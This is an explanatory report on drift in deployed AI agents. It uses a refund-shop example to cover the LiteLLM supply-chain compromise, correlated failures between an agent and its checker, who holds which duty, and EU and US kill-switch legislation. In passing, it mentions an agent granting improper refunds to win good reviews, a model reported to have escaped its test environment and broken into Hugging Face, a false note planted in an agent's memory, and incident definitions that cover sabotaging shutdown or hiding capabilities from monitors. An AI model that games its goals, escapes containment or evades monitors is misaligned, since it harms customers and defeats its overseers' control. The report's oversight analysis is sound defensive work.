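A gateway that serves several vendors usually holds a key for each, which makes it a valuable target. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives developers one interface to many vendors' models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), somebody published a malicious version of it on 24 March 2026 on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software, and a second soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

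The maintainers traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their release process. Attackers had compromised the scanner, and according to GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), this exposed the token used to publish LiteLLM. The malicious versions collected credentials and files and sent them to an outside server. GitLab advises anyone who installed and ran these versions to assume that every credential available to LiteLLM has leaked, and to replace them all.

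Customers who ran the official packaged version of the gateway were not affected, according to the maintainers' summary in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. That package specifies exact versions of its dependencies, so it didn't pick up the malicious releases. The maintainers found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release on 30 March, produced by a rebuilt release process with isolated environments and stronger checks.

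The attack is a good reason to keep the payment key out of the gateway. If the shop had run a malicious version, it would have had to replace its model vendors' keys, but a thief couldn't have used those keys to issue refunds. An attacker who controlled the gateway could still have altered the model's replies to propose false refunds, so the dispatcher should check every call, even those from the shop's own gateway. The credential service is an equally attractive target, so the shop should give it as few other jobs as possible.

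A gateway can also cause the drift it was supposed to help control. In July 2026, LiteLLM (2026) fixed a fault in how it translated and cached requests to Claude. New Claude models and Claude Code had begun to use system messages differently. The maintainers say the change was poorly documented, but they accepted responsibility because "customers run a gateway precisely so they do not have to track provider quirks".

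This weakens the argument that one layer can cover several vendors. The shop gets one place to set policy, but it depends on the gateway's maintainers to keep up with every vendor's changes. It should treat a gateway update like a model update by choosing the version, replaying the 500 test cases and keeping the old version ready.

### Why reliabilities can't simply be multiplied

Adding components also makes the whole system's reliability harder to work out. Suppose a refund comes out right only if the order lookup, the agent's decision and the dispatcher's check all work, and each works for 95% of refunds. If their failures are independent, 85.7% of refunds (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) come out right.

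But one unusual order might confuse more than one of them. Without assuming independence, the shop knows only that

max(0, Σpᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all work) ≤ min pᵢ

where pᵢ is the reliability of each component and m is the number of components. For three components at 95%, the guaranteed minimum is 2.85 − 2, or 85%. The chain does that badly if the three never fail on the same refund, because their failures then add up to 15%. If they always fail on the same refunds, the chain works 95% of the time.

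In this example, the assumption makes little difference, but the gap grows with longer chains. For 20 components at 95%, multiplying gives 36%, but the guaranteed minimum is zero. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that multiplying gives a cautious estimate when components tend to fail together, because overlapping failures spoil fewer refunds.

Assuming that components make errors independently becomes dangerous when one component's job is to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds a day and has drifted until 3% of them, or 300, are bad. The shop has a second model check every proposal, and it misjudges 5% of them. If its errors are independent of the agent's, it misses about 15 bad refunds a day. If they aren't, the 500 proposals it misjudges each day could include all 300 bad ones.

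The paper measures how often this kind of overlap happens. In its main experiment, two agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results, so no model judged another. The experiment had three versions, each with 6,000 tasks. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, a small open-weight model, and the researchers changed only the second agent's model.

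| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both expected to fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Another Mistral model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Google's Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Using two different models significantly weakened the association between their failures. Whether those two models came from the same vendor made no consistent difference, although the researchers had predicted it would.

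Even using a different model as the second agent gave limited protection. Gemma failed on 87% of the tasks that the first agent failed, compared with 92% for a second copy of Mistral Small. The second agent may have failed some of these tasks because it received the first agent's faulty work. But the same pattern appeared in smaller experiments where the agents worked separately, so faulty work passed between agents can't be the whole explanation. The tasks came from only six generators, and the models may have found the same ones hard.

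These results are only indirect evidence about judges, because the agents did the tasks themselves instead of assessing each other's answers. Spotting a bad refund may be easier than making the right decision. The models were also small and failed far more often than the shop's agent does. Still, the results are consistent with the study of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong often gave the same wrong answer.

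*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also cites work by McDonnell and colleagues on a system of three simpler, non-language models. The models agreed with each other in 57.2% of the errors, so an alarm triggered only by disagreement would have missed more than half of them.

The shop's checker should therefore differ from the agent in more than its underlying model. Ordinary code that compares the purchase date with the current return window doesn't share a language model's blind spots. For a worn coat, a clerk with a photograph may have evidence that neither model has seen. A second model is still useful for sorting cases, but the shop shouldn't count it as an independent safeguard until it has measured how many of the agent's actual mistakes the second model catches.

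A statistical model of how the failures overlap can give false confidence. The researchers constructed a case in which a standard model matched each component's failure rate and the overlap between every pair, but was wrong about how often all three failed together. With 250 observations, the model's nominal 95% lower limit was at or below the true reliability in 72 of 200 trials. With 2,000 observations, this fell to 2 of 200, because the extra data had narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

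Testing the whole chain is safer. If the shop ran 500 test refunds through its gateway, agent, checker and dispatcher and every one came out right, it could be 95% confident that the chain handled at least 99.4% of such refunds correctly, regardless of how the components' failures overlap. The test refunds would have to be a random sample of the shop's real traffic, and the result would no longer apply once somebody changed a model, a rule or the gateway.

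## What the application owner must do, and how duties are divided

In the refund example, an end-to-end test is useful only if somebody knows which refunds are correct. Only the shop, as the application owner, can establish that and work out how much it costs to keep an honest customer waiting.

### What only the application owner can supply

A model can do serious harm while a vendor's measures look stable. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a fraud model that, after retraining, began to rely on a feature linked to a protected characteristic. It still declined 12.4% of transactions, and losses from missed fraud barely rose. But the share of legitimate customers it wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% in one group and fell to 5% in the other. The alarm on the total cost of wrong decisions never fired, partly because the simulation priced a wrongly declined customer at a tenth of a missed fraud.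 An alarm on how confidently wrong the model was did fire, after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions.

The data were synthetic, but a real company would also have to decide how much a wrongly declined customer costs and which groups to compare, and a vendor has no basis for making either decision.

The shop faces a similar choice over refunds without tracking numbers. A bad refund costs it £40 and a clerk's check costs £1. If delaying a valid refund costs d pounds in complaints and lost customers, holding a refund is worthwhile when the probability p that it is bad satisfies

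p > (1 + d) / (40 + d)

The share of refunds without tracking numbers that are bad rises from 17% on a normal day to 38% after drift. If clerks catch every bad refund, the best rule depends only on d.

| Cost of delaying a valid refund | Break-even share of bad refunds | Best rule for refunds without tracking numbers |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 7% | Hold them every day |
| £10 | 22% | Hold them only after a breach |
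| £30 | 44% | Never hold them |

The monitor's output is the same in all three rows, so an outsider couldn't choose between them. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, similarly calls the choice of threshold for flagging unsupported answers an accountability decision as well as a technical one. It recommends that the organisation record its reasons for the choice.

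Aldridge and Krawciw want staff outside the development team to set and review the agent's spending caps, because a team judged on the quality of the agent's conversations shouldn't have sole control over how much the agent can spend.

The shop also has to supply outcomes. In the fraud simulation, the alarm depends on knowing which transactions were fraudulent, and a real company might wait weeks for customers to dispute them. If the gateway's operator runs the refund monitor, the shop should send it a daily list of refund references, marked to show whether each refund proved correct. The list doesn't need names or card numbers. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that contracts specify which data a company must never send to a supplier.

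The shop needs a manual alternative because a vendor can offer another model but not staff who know the shop's policy. The shop should also practise using this alternative. For one hour every three months, clerks could handle all the refunds. Each exercise would cover 417 refunds and take 28 hours of clerks' time, at a cost of about £417. It would show whether the clerks can still find the right records and whether the gateway can send them the work.

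Finally, only the shop can tell the affected customers, because the vendor doesn't know who they are. The shop may also have to answer for the agent's mistakes. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

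### Five duties across three layers

A response to drift involves five duties: detecting the problem, deciding what to do, enforcing the decision, repairing what went wrong and notifying the people affected. Each layer can do part of every duty.

| Duty | Model vendor | Composition layer | Application owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Faults that affect many customers | Changes in prompts, tool calls, memory and model identifiers | Refunds that break policy, missing parcels, complaints |
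| Decide | Whether to reverse a release | Nothing beyond agreed emergency rules | Thresholds, responses and when to resume |
| Enforce | Filters and account limits | Holds, blocks, caps and removal of tools | Limits at the payment service, or a full stop |
| Restore | Model versions and serving software | Prompts, memory and routing | Refund policy, customers' accounts and money |
| Notify | Customers that use the model | The shop, about blocks and changes | Shoppers and staff |

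The application owner should make most of the decisions, and the composition layer should enforce them. The vendor has to send the first notice about a faulty model, but the notice won't reach a shopper unless the shop passes it on.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide similar duties among agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms in a report on managing the risks of agents. The report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. The shop is the deployer, and either it or a supplier could be the agent developer. The vendor may also run the cloud platform.

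Two of the report's ten principles apply directly to drift. Runtime assurance means a running agent still meets the standards it passed before launch. Interruptibility means people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and the agent can't tamper with the controls.

| Party | Runtime assurance | Interruptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build memory checkpoints and check new information before the agent stores it | Build stop and redirect controls outside the agent's reasoning |
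| Deployer | Set thresholds, keep sessions separate, decide when to restore memory | Set thresholds in proportion to the severity of the problem |
| Cloud platform | Isolate each session and clear its data at the end | No separate duty |
| Shared | Run drift detection independently of the agent | Reverse the agent's effects, a task for whoever controls the execution environment |

Both principles have the deployer set the thresholds, as in the refund example. The shared duties are harder to apply. The developer, the platform or an independent party may run drift detection, so if a shop buys an agent from one company and hosts it with another, each company could assume the other is running it. The shop should state in writing who is responsible.

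The rule for reversing effects works for a deleted file, because whoever runs the computer may have a backup, but not for a refund. The company that hosts the agent can't ask a customer to send money back, so the shop has to do it.

Neither principle assigns duties to the company that trains the model or covers telling affected customers. Under a separate principle on identity, model developers should signal material changes so that deployers can check the agent again. Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. This division of duties reflects published guidance and company practice, and nobody has tested whether it leads to faster or better responses than another would.

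### One alarm, three causes

Who is best placed to respond depends on what caused the drift. Suppose the shop's monitor detects too many bad refunds. The vendor may have changed the model without notice, the agent may have stored a false note in its memory, or the shop may have changed its policy without updating the agent.

| Cause | Who sees it first | Who can act first | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
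| Silent vendor update | The vendor sees the change, the shop sees the harm | The composition layer, under the shop's rules | The vendor |
| Corrupted memory | The memory store's operator if it checks new notes, otherwise the shop | The memory store's operator | The operator, with the shop's help |
| Refund policy changed without updating the agent | The shop | The shop | The shop |

**Silent vendor update.** The vendor knows at once that it has changed the model, but not that the new version breaks the shop's policy. Once the shop's monitor detects the harm, the dispatcher can hold refunds that have no tracking number. If the clerks catch every bad refund among those held, about 60 bad ones a day will still get through, fewer than the 100 on a normal day without the hold. The shop can therefore wait for the vendor's repair, even if it takes more than a week.

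Suppose the agent drifted because of the false note in its memory that loyal customers don't need a receipt. The model hasn't changed, so neither the vendor nor an hourly test of the model alone will find the problem. The memory store's operator could have caught the note by comparing it with the refund policy when the agent wrote it. If it didn't, the shop can run its 500 test cases with and without the agent's memory. If the agent fails only with its memory, the notes are the likely cause. The operator can withhold them immediately and restore a snapshot, but it needs the shop to say which notes written after the snapshot are true. Clerks also have to review the refunds that relied on the false note.

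Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 but doesn't update the agent, and 5% of requests are for goods bought 31 to 60 days ago. If the monitor uses the new policy, the rate of bad refunds jumps from 1% to about 6%. The first window of 500 requests will almost certainly trigger the alarm after 72 minutes. By then the agent will have approved about 25 late returns.

But if somebody also forgot to update the monitor, it would count the agent's approvals of late returns as correct. If the finance team noticed a week later, the shop would have paid 3,500 of these refunds, worth £140,000. The 500 test cases could make the problem worse because their stored answers follow the old policy, so an outdated agent would pass and a corrected one would fail.

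The shop can prevent this by keeping the return window in one file that the agent, dispatcher, monitor and test cases all use. After an alarm, the shop should check its own recent changes first, since this takes minutes and needs nobody else's help.

### When no alarm fires

All three examples depend on the monitor eventually detecting something. Iyer describes a case in which it doesn't, called silent boundary contract drift. One team updates a model, and its outputs begin to vary more. Their average and format stay the same, so the team sends no notice. Another team's software, which treats each output as exact, starts to fail occasionally. That team's engineers may spend weeks looking for a bug in their own code.

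Suppose the shop's agent gives each refund a fraud score from 0 to 1, and the payment software refuses any refund that scores above 0.8. Scores for valid refunds follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so the software refuses 0.6% of them, or about 61 a day. A vendor update then raises the standard deviation to 0.15 without changing the average. The software now refuses 2.3% of valid refunds, or about 225 a day.

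A monitor that tracks the average score would miss this, and so would the shop's main monitor, which counts proposals that break policy but not valid refunds that the payment software refuses. About 164 more honest customers would be turned away each day, and neither monitor would raise an alarm. If the shop complained, the vendor could reply that the scores were within their normal range.

Iyer scores cases like this from 0 to 2 on detection, containment and escalation. Silent boundary drift gets 0 for detection because no alarm fires, 1 for containment because somebody can reverse the update by hand after finding the cause, and 0 for escalation because nobody owns the problem. The total is 1 out of 6, or 3 if the receiving software expects outputs to vary and checks for changes in their spread.

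These scores come from a model of how teams work, not from observations. The model assumes that teams running agents have no named owner for the boundary between systems, the rules governing tools or chains of actions. When Iyer added those three owners, all five low-scoring cases for such teams disappeared. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption, but this test doesn't show how often the assumption is true. Iyer's supporting evidence is a set of public incidents and a questionnaire completed by three engineering managers. Two of the three wanted software that allows for variation but didn't expect to get it.

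The closest real example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging and treated the estimates as actual income. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. Iyer acknowledges that the estimates came from simple arithmetic, not a trained model, but the receiving system made the same mistake of treating an uncertain figure as fact.

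Iyer recommends monitoring the spread of outputs at the boundary and having the two teams jointly name an owner with authority to correct records on both sides. The owner needs that authority because reversing the model update doesn't correct decisions the other team has already made. For example, it wouldn't pay the customers whose refunds the shop had refused. Jointly naming an owner is reasonable for two teams in one company, but a large vendor is unlikely to do so with each of its customers. The shop should therefore name its own owner and have that person watch refusals as well as payments.

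### What to ask of the vendor

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that accountability "most often breaks in practice" at the boundary with the model provider. Inside a company, managers can order a team to change a threshold or investigate a fault. They can't give orders to the provider, and they usually can't force it to announce updates. They can only choose another model or rely on the contract or the provider's legal duties.

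The argument fits the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic, where customers had to wait for the companies to act. But "most often" is a judgement, because the review covers 122 studies without counting where accountability failed. Its framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, which isn't true when an agent issues refunds by itself.

Aldridge and Krawciw suggest several ways to narrow the gap:

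- **A named owner.** One person at the customer is responsible for the whole chain of components, separately from the people who manage each supplier.
- **Version attestation.** The customer records the vendor's model identifier and version for every request, so that it can connect a change in results with an update.
- **Replay access.** The vendor lets the customer rerun a decision on the same version with one input changed and everything else fixed.

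Replay would let the shop submit the same coat twice, with purchase dates 29 and 31 days ago. If the agent approved both under a 30-day policy, the shop would know that the agent was ignoring the date. In one simulation of a trading system, Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor detected drift after 7 periods with replay access and 55 without it. Across a range of settings, the monitor was about three times slower on average without replay, which is a better guide to the benefit than the single run.

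The first request needs no agreement from the vendor. Vendors already offer part of the other two, but with important gaps.

| Request | What is already available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version attestation | Dated or versioned identifiers from all nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined | Proof of which version answered, and a record of filters and routing |
| Replay access | The customer can resend old requests while the version remains available | Access after the vendor retires the version |
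| Notice of changes | Warning before some retirements, such as the month GitHub gave Copilot users | Warning of changes under the same name |

Some errors take 14 days to appear, so the vendor may retire a model before the shop discovers its mistakes. If the agent approves a refund two days before the vendor retires the model, the shop won't know that the parcel is missing until 12 days after the retirement. The shop should ask the vendor to keep each version available for testing for at least two weeks after it stops handling live requests. It should also get written permission to run tests, in case the vendor's terms restrict benchmarking.

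Vendors may not agree to stronger terms, and Aldridge and Krawciw give no example of one that has. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) instead advises technology companies that build on other firms' models to write contracts that describe drift as a natural characteristic of AI and not a breach of warranty, cap liability for autonomous decisions, and require customers to have people check critical work. This advice is for sellers, so it shows what a customer may face in negotiations but not what most customers sign.

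The sellers have a point, because they can't control a customer's requests or policies. If the shop forgets to tell its agent about a new return window, its supplier shouldn't pay. But the same clause could excuse a supplier that released a faulty update. A fairer contract would divide responsibility by cause, and the version records and replay access would help both sides establish the cause.

Compensation is unlikely to cover the loss. Suppose the shop pays its vendor 2p per refund, or £6,000 a month. Even if the vendor returned the whole month's fees, that would cover only 8% of the £72,000 the shop would lose in a nine-day fault. A small customer should prioritise early notice, continued access to old versions and the right to leave quickly.

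### Security, platform or application team

The application owner still has to decide which of its own teams will act on an alarm. According to ISACA, most companies haven't settled this. Its article recommends a "security-led, platform-implemented and application-integrated" approach. The security team sets the objectives and the thresholds for escalation, the platform team builds and runs the shared enforcement system, and the application teams connect their agents to it.

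This is one practitioner's opinion, and it suits the article's example of an AI assistant that retrieves documents an employee isn't allowed to see, because security teams already decide who may see what. Refund drift is different because nobody has broken in, and the right threshold depends on how bad it is to delay an honest customer.

| Team | Why it might lead | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
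| Security | It has experience of incidents and authority to stop systems | It may not know what a delayed refund costs |
| Platform | It runs the gateway and can act fastest | It may favour keeping traffic moving and doesn't know the refund policy |
| Application | It knows the policy, the customers and the outcomes | It may loosen limits to process refunds faster |

Gartner would give responsibility to a single business executive with a budget, rather than to engineers, because drift can affect prices and revenue. This is closer to what the shop needs. The head of refunds should set the drift thresholds and decide when to resume normal service, while the platform team runs the dispatcher. The security team should control the payment keys and be able to stop the agent if they suspect an attack. The finance team should approve the spending limits, so that the team responsible for fast refunds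 can't raise them on its own.

In a small shop, one engineer may do most of these jobs, but somebody else should still approve the spending limits.

The person in charge also needs a deputy. Suppose only the head of refunds can approve a hold, and the monitor reports a breach at 6 pm on Friday. If nobody acts until 9 am on Monday, the agent will issue about 525 more bad refunds than normal, costing the shop £21,000. The shop should authorise the dispatcher in advance to hold refunds that have no tracking number, and keep somebody on call who can approve stronger measures.

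## What laws and standards require

The shop has a financial reason to let its dispatcher hold refunds automatically on a Friday night, but probably no legal duty to do so. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to build in a way to stop their systems, to keep monitoring them, and to act when they learn of a problem, but it doesn't require any system to slow down, stop or return to an earlier version automatically when it drifts.

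### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. These systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, marking exams and assessing credit. Refunds aren't on the list, so the shop's refund agent would normally fall outside these rules.

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU and buys a second agent that decides who may pay in instalments. This use is on the list because it involves assessing a person's creditworthiness. The software company is the provider because it sells the agent under its own name, and the shop is the deployer because it uses the agent in its business.

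| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and halt it in a safe state |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately if there is reason to think it breaks the Act |
| 26 | Deployer | Put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
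| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help each supplier will give |

If the instalment agent drifted and began to reject far more applicants from one ethnic group, it could put those applicants' fundamental rights at risk. The shop would have to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the national regulator without undue delay. The provider would have to investigate the cause with the shop, fix or disable the agent, and inform its other customers.

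If the agent drifted towards approving people who never pay, the shop would lose money but would have no duty to suspend it, because nobody's health, safety or rights would be at risk. The provider might still have to act, since Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life.

Article 14's stop control is for people to use, and the Act doesn't require a monitor to trigger it. But an alarm can have legal effects, because it may give the provider reason to think the system breaks the Act. If nobody read the alarm from Friday evening to Monday morning, the provider would struggle to argue that it had acted immediately. An automatic suspension would help, although the shop would still need trained people in charge.

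None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When a gateway company becomes a provider

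The Act has no category for the composition layer. A company's role depends on what it does with the system and whose name is on it.

| What the company does | Likely role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Sells a complete instalment agent under its own name | Provider |
| Uses the agent to assess its own customers | Deployer |
| Supplies the provider with a gateway or memory store for the agent | Supplier, with a written agreement under Article 25 |
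| Publishes a gateway under a free and open-source licence | Exempt from the written agreement |
| Runs a gateway that the deployer has hired | Possibly none |

The last row shows a gap. Suppose the shop buys the instalment agent from one company and hires another to run the gateway between the agent and the shop's payment system. The gateway operator may be the company that can stop the agent fastest. On a plain reading, though, it is neither a provider nor a deployer, because it doesn't sell the agent or use it for its own business. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers, but the operator supplies the shop, so its duties would come mainly from its contract with the shop.

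A company also becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that somebody else sold, and the system remains high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its compliance assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

Throttling an agent or restoring a version that the provider has already assessed is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But if the gateway automatically switched the instalment agent to another vendor's model that nobody had assessed, that could count as one. The company responsible for the switch could then take on all the provider's duties during an emergency. To avoid this, the provider should include the fallback model and any other planned interventions in its original assessment.

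Changing a system's purpose can have the same effect. If the shop told its refund agent to start deciding who may pay in instalments, the agent would become a high-risk system and the shop its provider. The original provider would have to give the shop information and technical access, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

### Separate duties for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their reach or capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

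Since August 2025, Article 55 has required vendors of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These duties apply whatever customers use the models for. A rise in bad refunds at one shop would not be a systemic risk, so Article 55 wouldn't require the vendor to act on it.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, correctly points out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains no "red button". Other parts of the Act provide for something closer to one, though people decide whether to use it. Article 14 gives a stop button as an example of the control that high-risk systems need, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

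### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, includes most of the responses the shop might use against drift. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through an interface or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing.

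A company could qualify without training the model, because the bill also covers companies that operate a system containing it. A large cloud platform that sells access to other companies' models might therefore have to comply. The shop and most gateway operators would earn too little to qualify.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

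- stop the system from processing requests
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' press release, says companies would also have to be able to throttle their systems. But the bill itself would only require DHS to consider mandating this, along with the ability to disable a capability or move work to a backup system or an earlier version. These measures would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, and would have to match how severe and immediate the risk was.

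DHS could also order a company to act, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
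4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Ordinary drift at one shop, such as the nine-day fault that would cost it £72,000, would fall far below the $100 million damage threshold. But if a vendor's update caused the same fault at 1,400 similar shops, their combined losses of about £101 million would exceed it. No single shop would know this, so the vendor or DHS would have to add up the losses.

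The loss-of-control definition has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover the customer-service agent that granted improper refunds to earn good reviews, because its operator never intended that goal. DHS could order only a proportionate response, but the definition still gives the department wide discretion.

The press release argues that the bill would address two events in 2026, but the order power might not have applied to either. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the model left its controlled environment, but the text doesn't settle this. The other was the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, for which the government used an export law. Finding a way around the model's safeguards doesn't clearly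 match any of the four kinds of incident.

After an order, the company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where it could. DHS would then check that it had complied. A company that violated the order provisions could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. DHS would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before DHS's deadline passed. If the shop had no fallback, it would have to delay about 69,000 valid refunds that week. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill would give the shop no right of its own to appeal.

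Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, listed in U.S. Congress records as H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. On 6 August, Lieu's office published *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), in which he called for Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House was about to break until after the midterm elections, which made significant action unlikely before then.

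### The emergency-button bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced AI systems to have a kill switch, but the companies that develop them would decide when to use it, and the government would have no power to activate it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to speed up the bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and that Senator Rand Paul objected.

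The objection stopped the shortcut but didn't defeat the bill. However, Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before that there was no timetable for a vote, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

Two other House proposals would put responsibility elsewhere.

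| Proposal | Who would act | What they could or must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies and DHS | Companies maintain the ability to stop their systems, and DHS can order them to use it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | AI developers | Build a kill switch and decide when to use it |
| Frontier Act | The Commerce Secretary | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
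| Stop Rogue AI Act | The US standards agency, NIST | Write guidelines that help organisations track and control AI agents |

Of the four bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant to the shop but the least forceful. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes the bill's aim as helping businesses and federal agencies detect and stop dangerous agents in their own networks. The other three bills deal with developers, large platforms or whole models, and would do little about an agent that drifted because of a false note in its memory.

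### Arguments over a mandatory switch

Supporters argue that nothing currently guarantees that AI companies can stop their own systems. In the sponsors' press release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to brakes, which let people drive faster, and predicts that companies with good controls will win more customers. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that customers could rely on controls they can verify instead of a vendor's assurances. Neither offers evidence that the requirement would increase sales or trust, but a tested stop control is useful either way.

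In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited by ITPro, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%, but it sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. The bills wouldn't close this gap, because they mainly cover the companies that supply the models.

Some opponents doubt that a switch could work. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares it to shutting down the internet. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point tells ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it first. These are good objections to a switch for all AI, but they are weaker against a switch for one company's hosted model, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer in June. A vendor can't do the same with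 open weights that people have already downloaded.

The risk of disruption is a better objection. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could interrupt customers' work, especially if the government used the power too readily or without clear standards. The AI Kill Switch Act directs DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but a shop's refunds wouldn't count as critical infrastructure, so the shop would still need its clerks or a second vendor to handle them.

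Paul objected to an open-ended mandate. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. The House bill partly addresses Paul's objection by covering only systems that are expensive to develop and bring in a lot of revenue. But a prescription checker built on one of those systems would stop working if the underlying system stopped, unless it had a fallback.

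In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government rejected it. According to TechRadar, the government said that Britain couldn't just turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them abroad. That argument is strong for misuse by foreign attackers but weak for drift, because stopping a faulty agent in Britain would protect its British customers whatever happened abroad.

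The TechRadar article favors having companies map the systems an agent can reach and be able to revoke its access to each one. For the refund agent, this is better than shutting down the model, and the shop can do it without a new law. But it wouldn't help with a vendor fault that affected thousands of customers, so it is a poor reason to reject a duty on vendors.

IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should press the stop button. They need separate buttons, so that the vendor can stop its model and the customer can stop its own agent without asking the vendor.

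### Voluntary standards in the US and China

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, comes closer to addressing drift than the US bills do. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for using those mechanisms (MANAGE 2.4). At the shop, superseding the agent could mean replacing it with another model or with clerks, and disengaging it could mean removing its payment tool.

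This provision would cover an agent that breaks the refund policy three times as often as before, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act depends on deaths or huge losses. But the framework doesn't specify a threshold or a time limit, or require the response to be automatic.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists circuit breakers in its AI Safety Governance Framework among its measures for keeping people in control of AI systems. The term suggests something closer to an automatic response than Article 14's stop button, but the framework leaves companies to decide what should trip the breaker.

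Neither framework is legally binding, nor is the advice from Bengio and colleagues on dividing duties between developers, deployers and cloud platforms. A contract can make any of them binding between two companies. For example, the shop could require its gateway's operator to follow MANAGE 2.4, and could add the thresholds and deadlines the provision lacks.

### A precedent from stock trading

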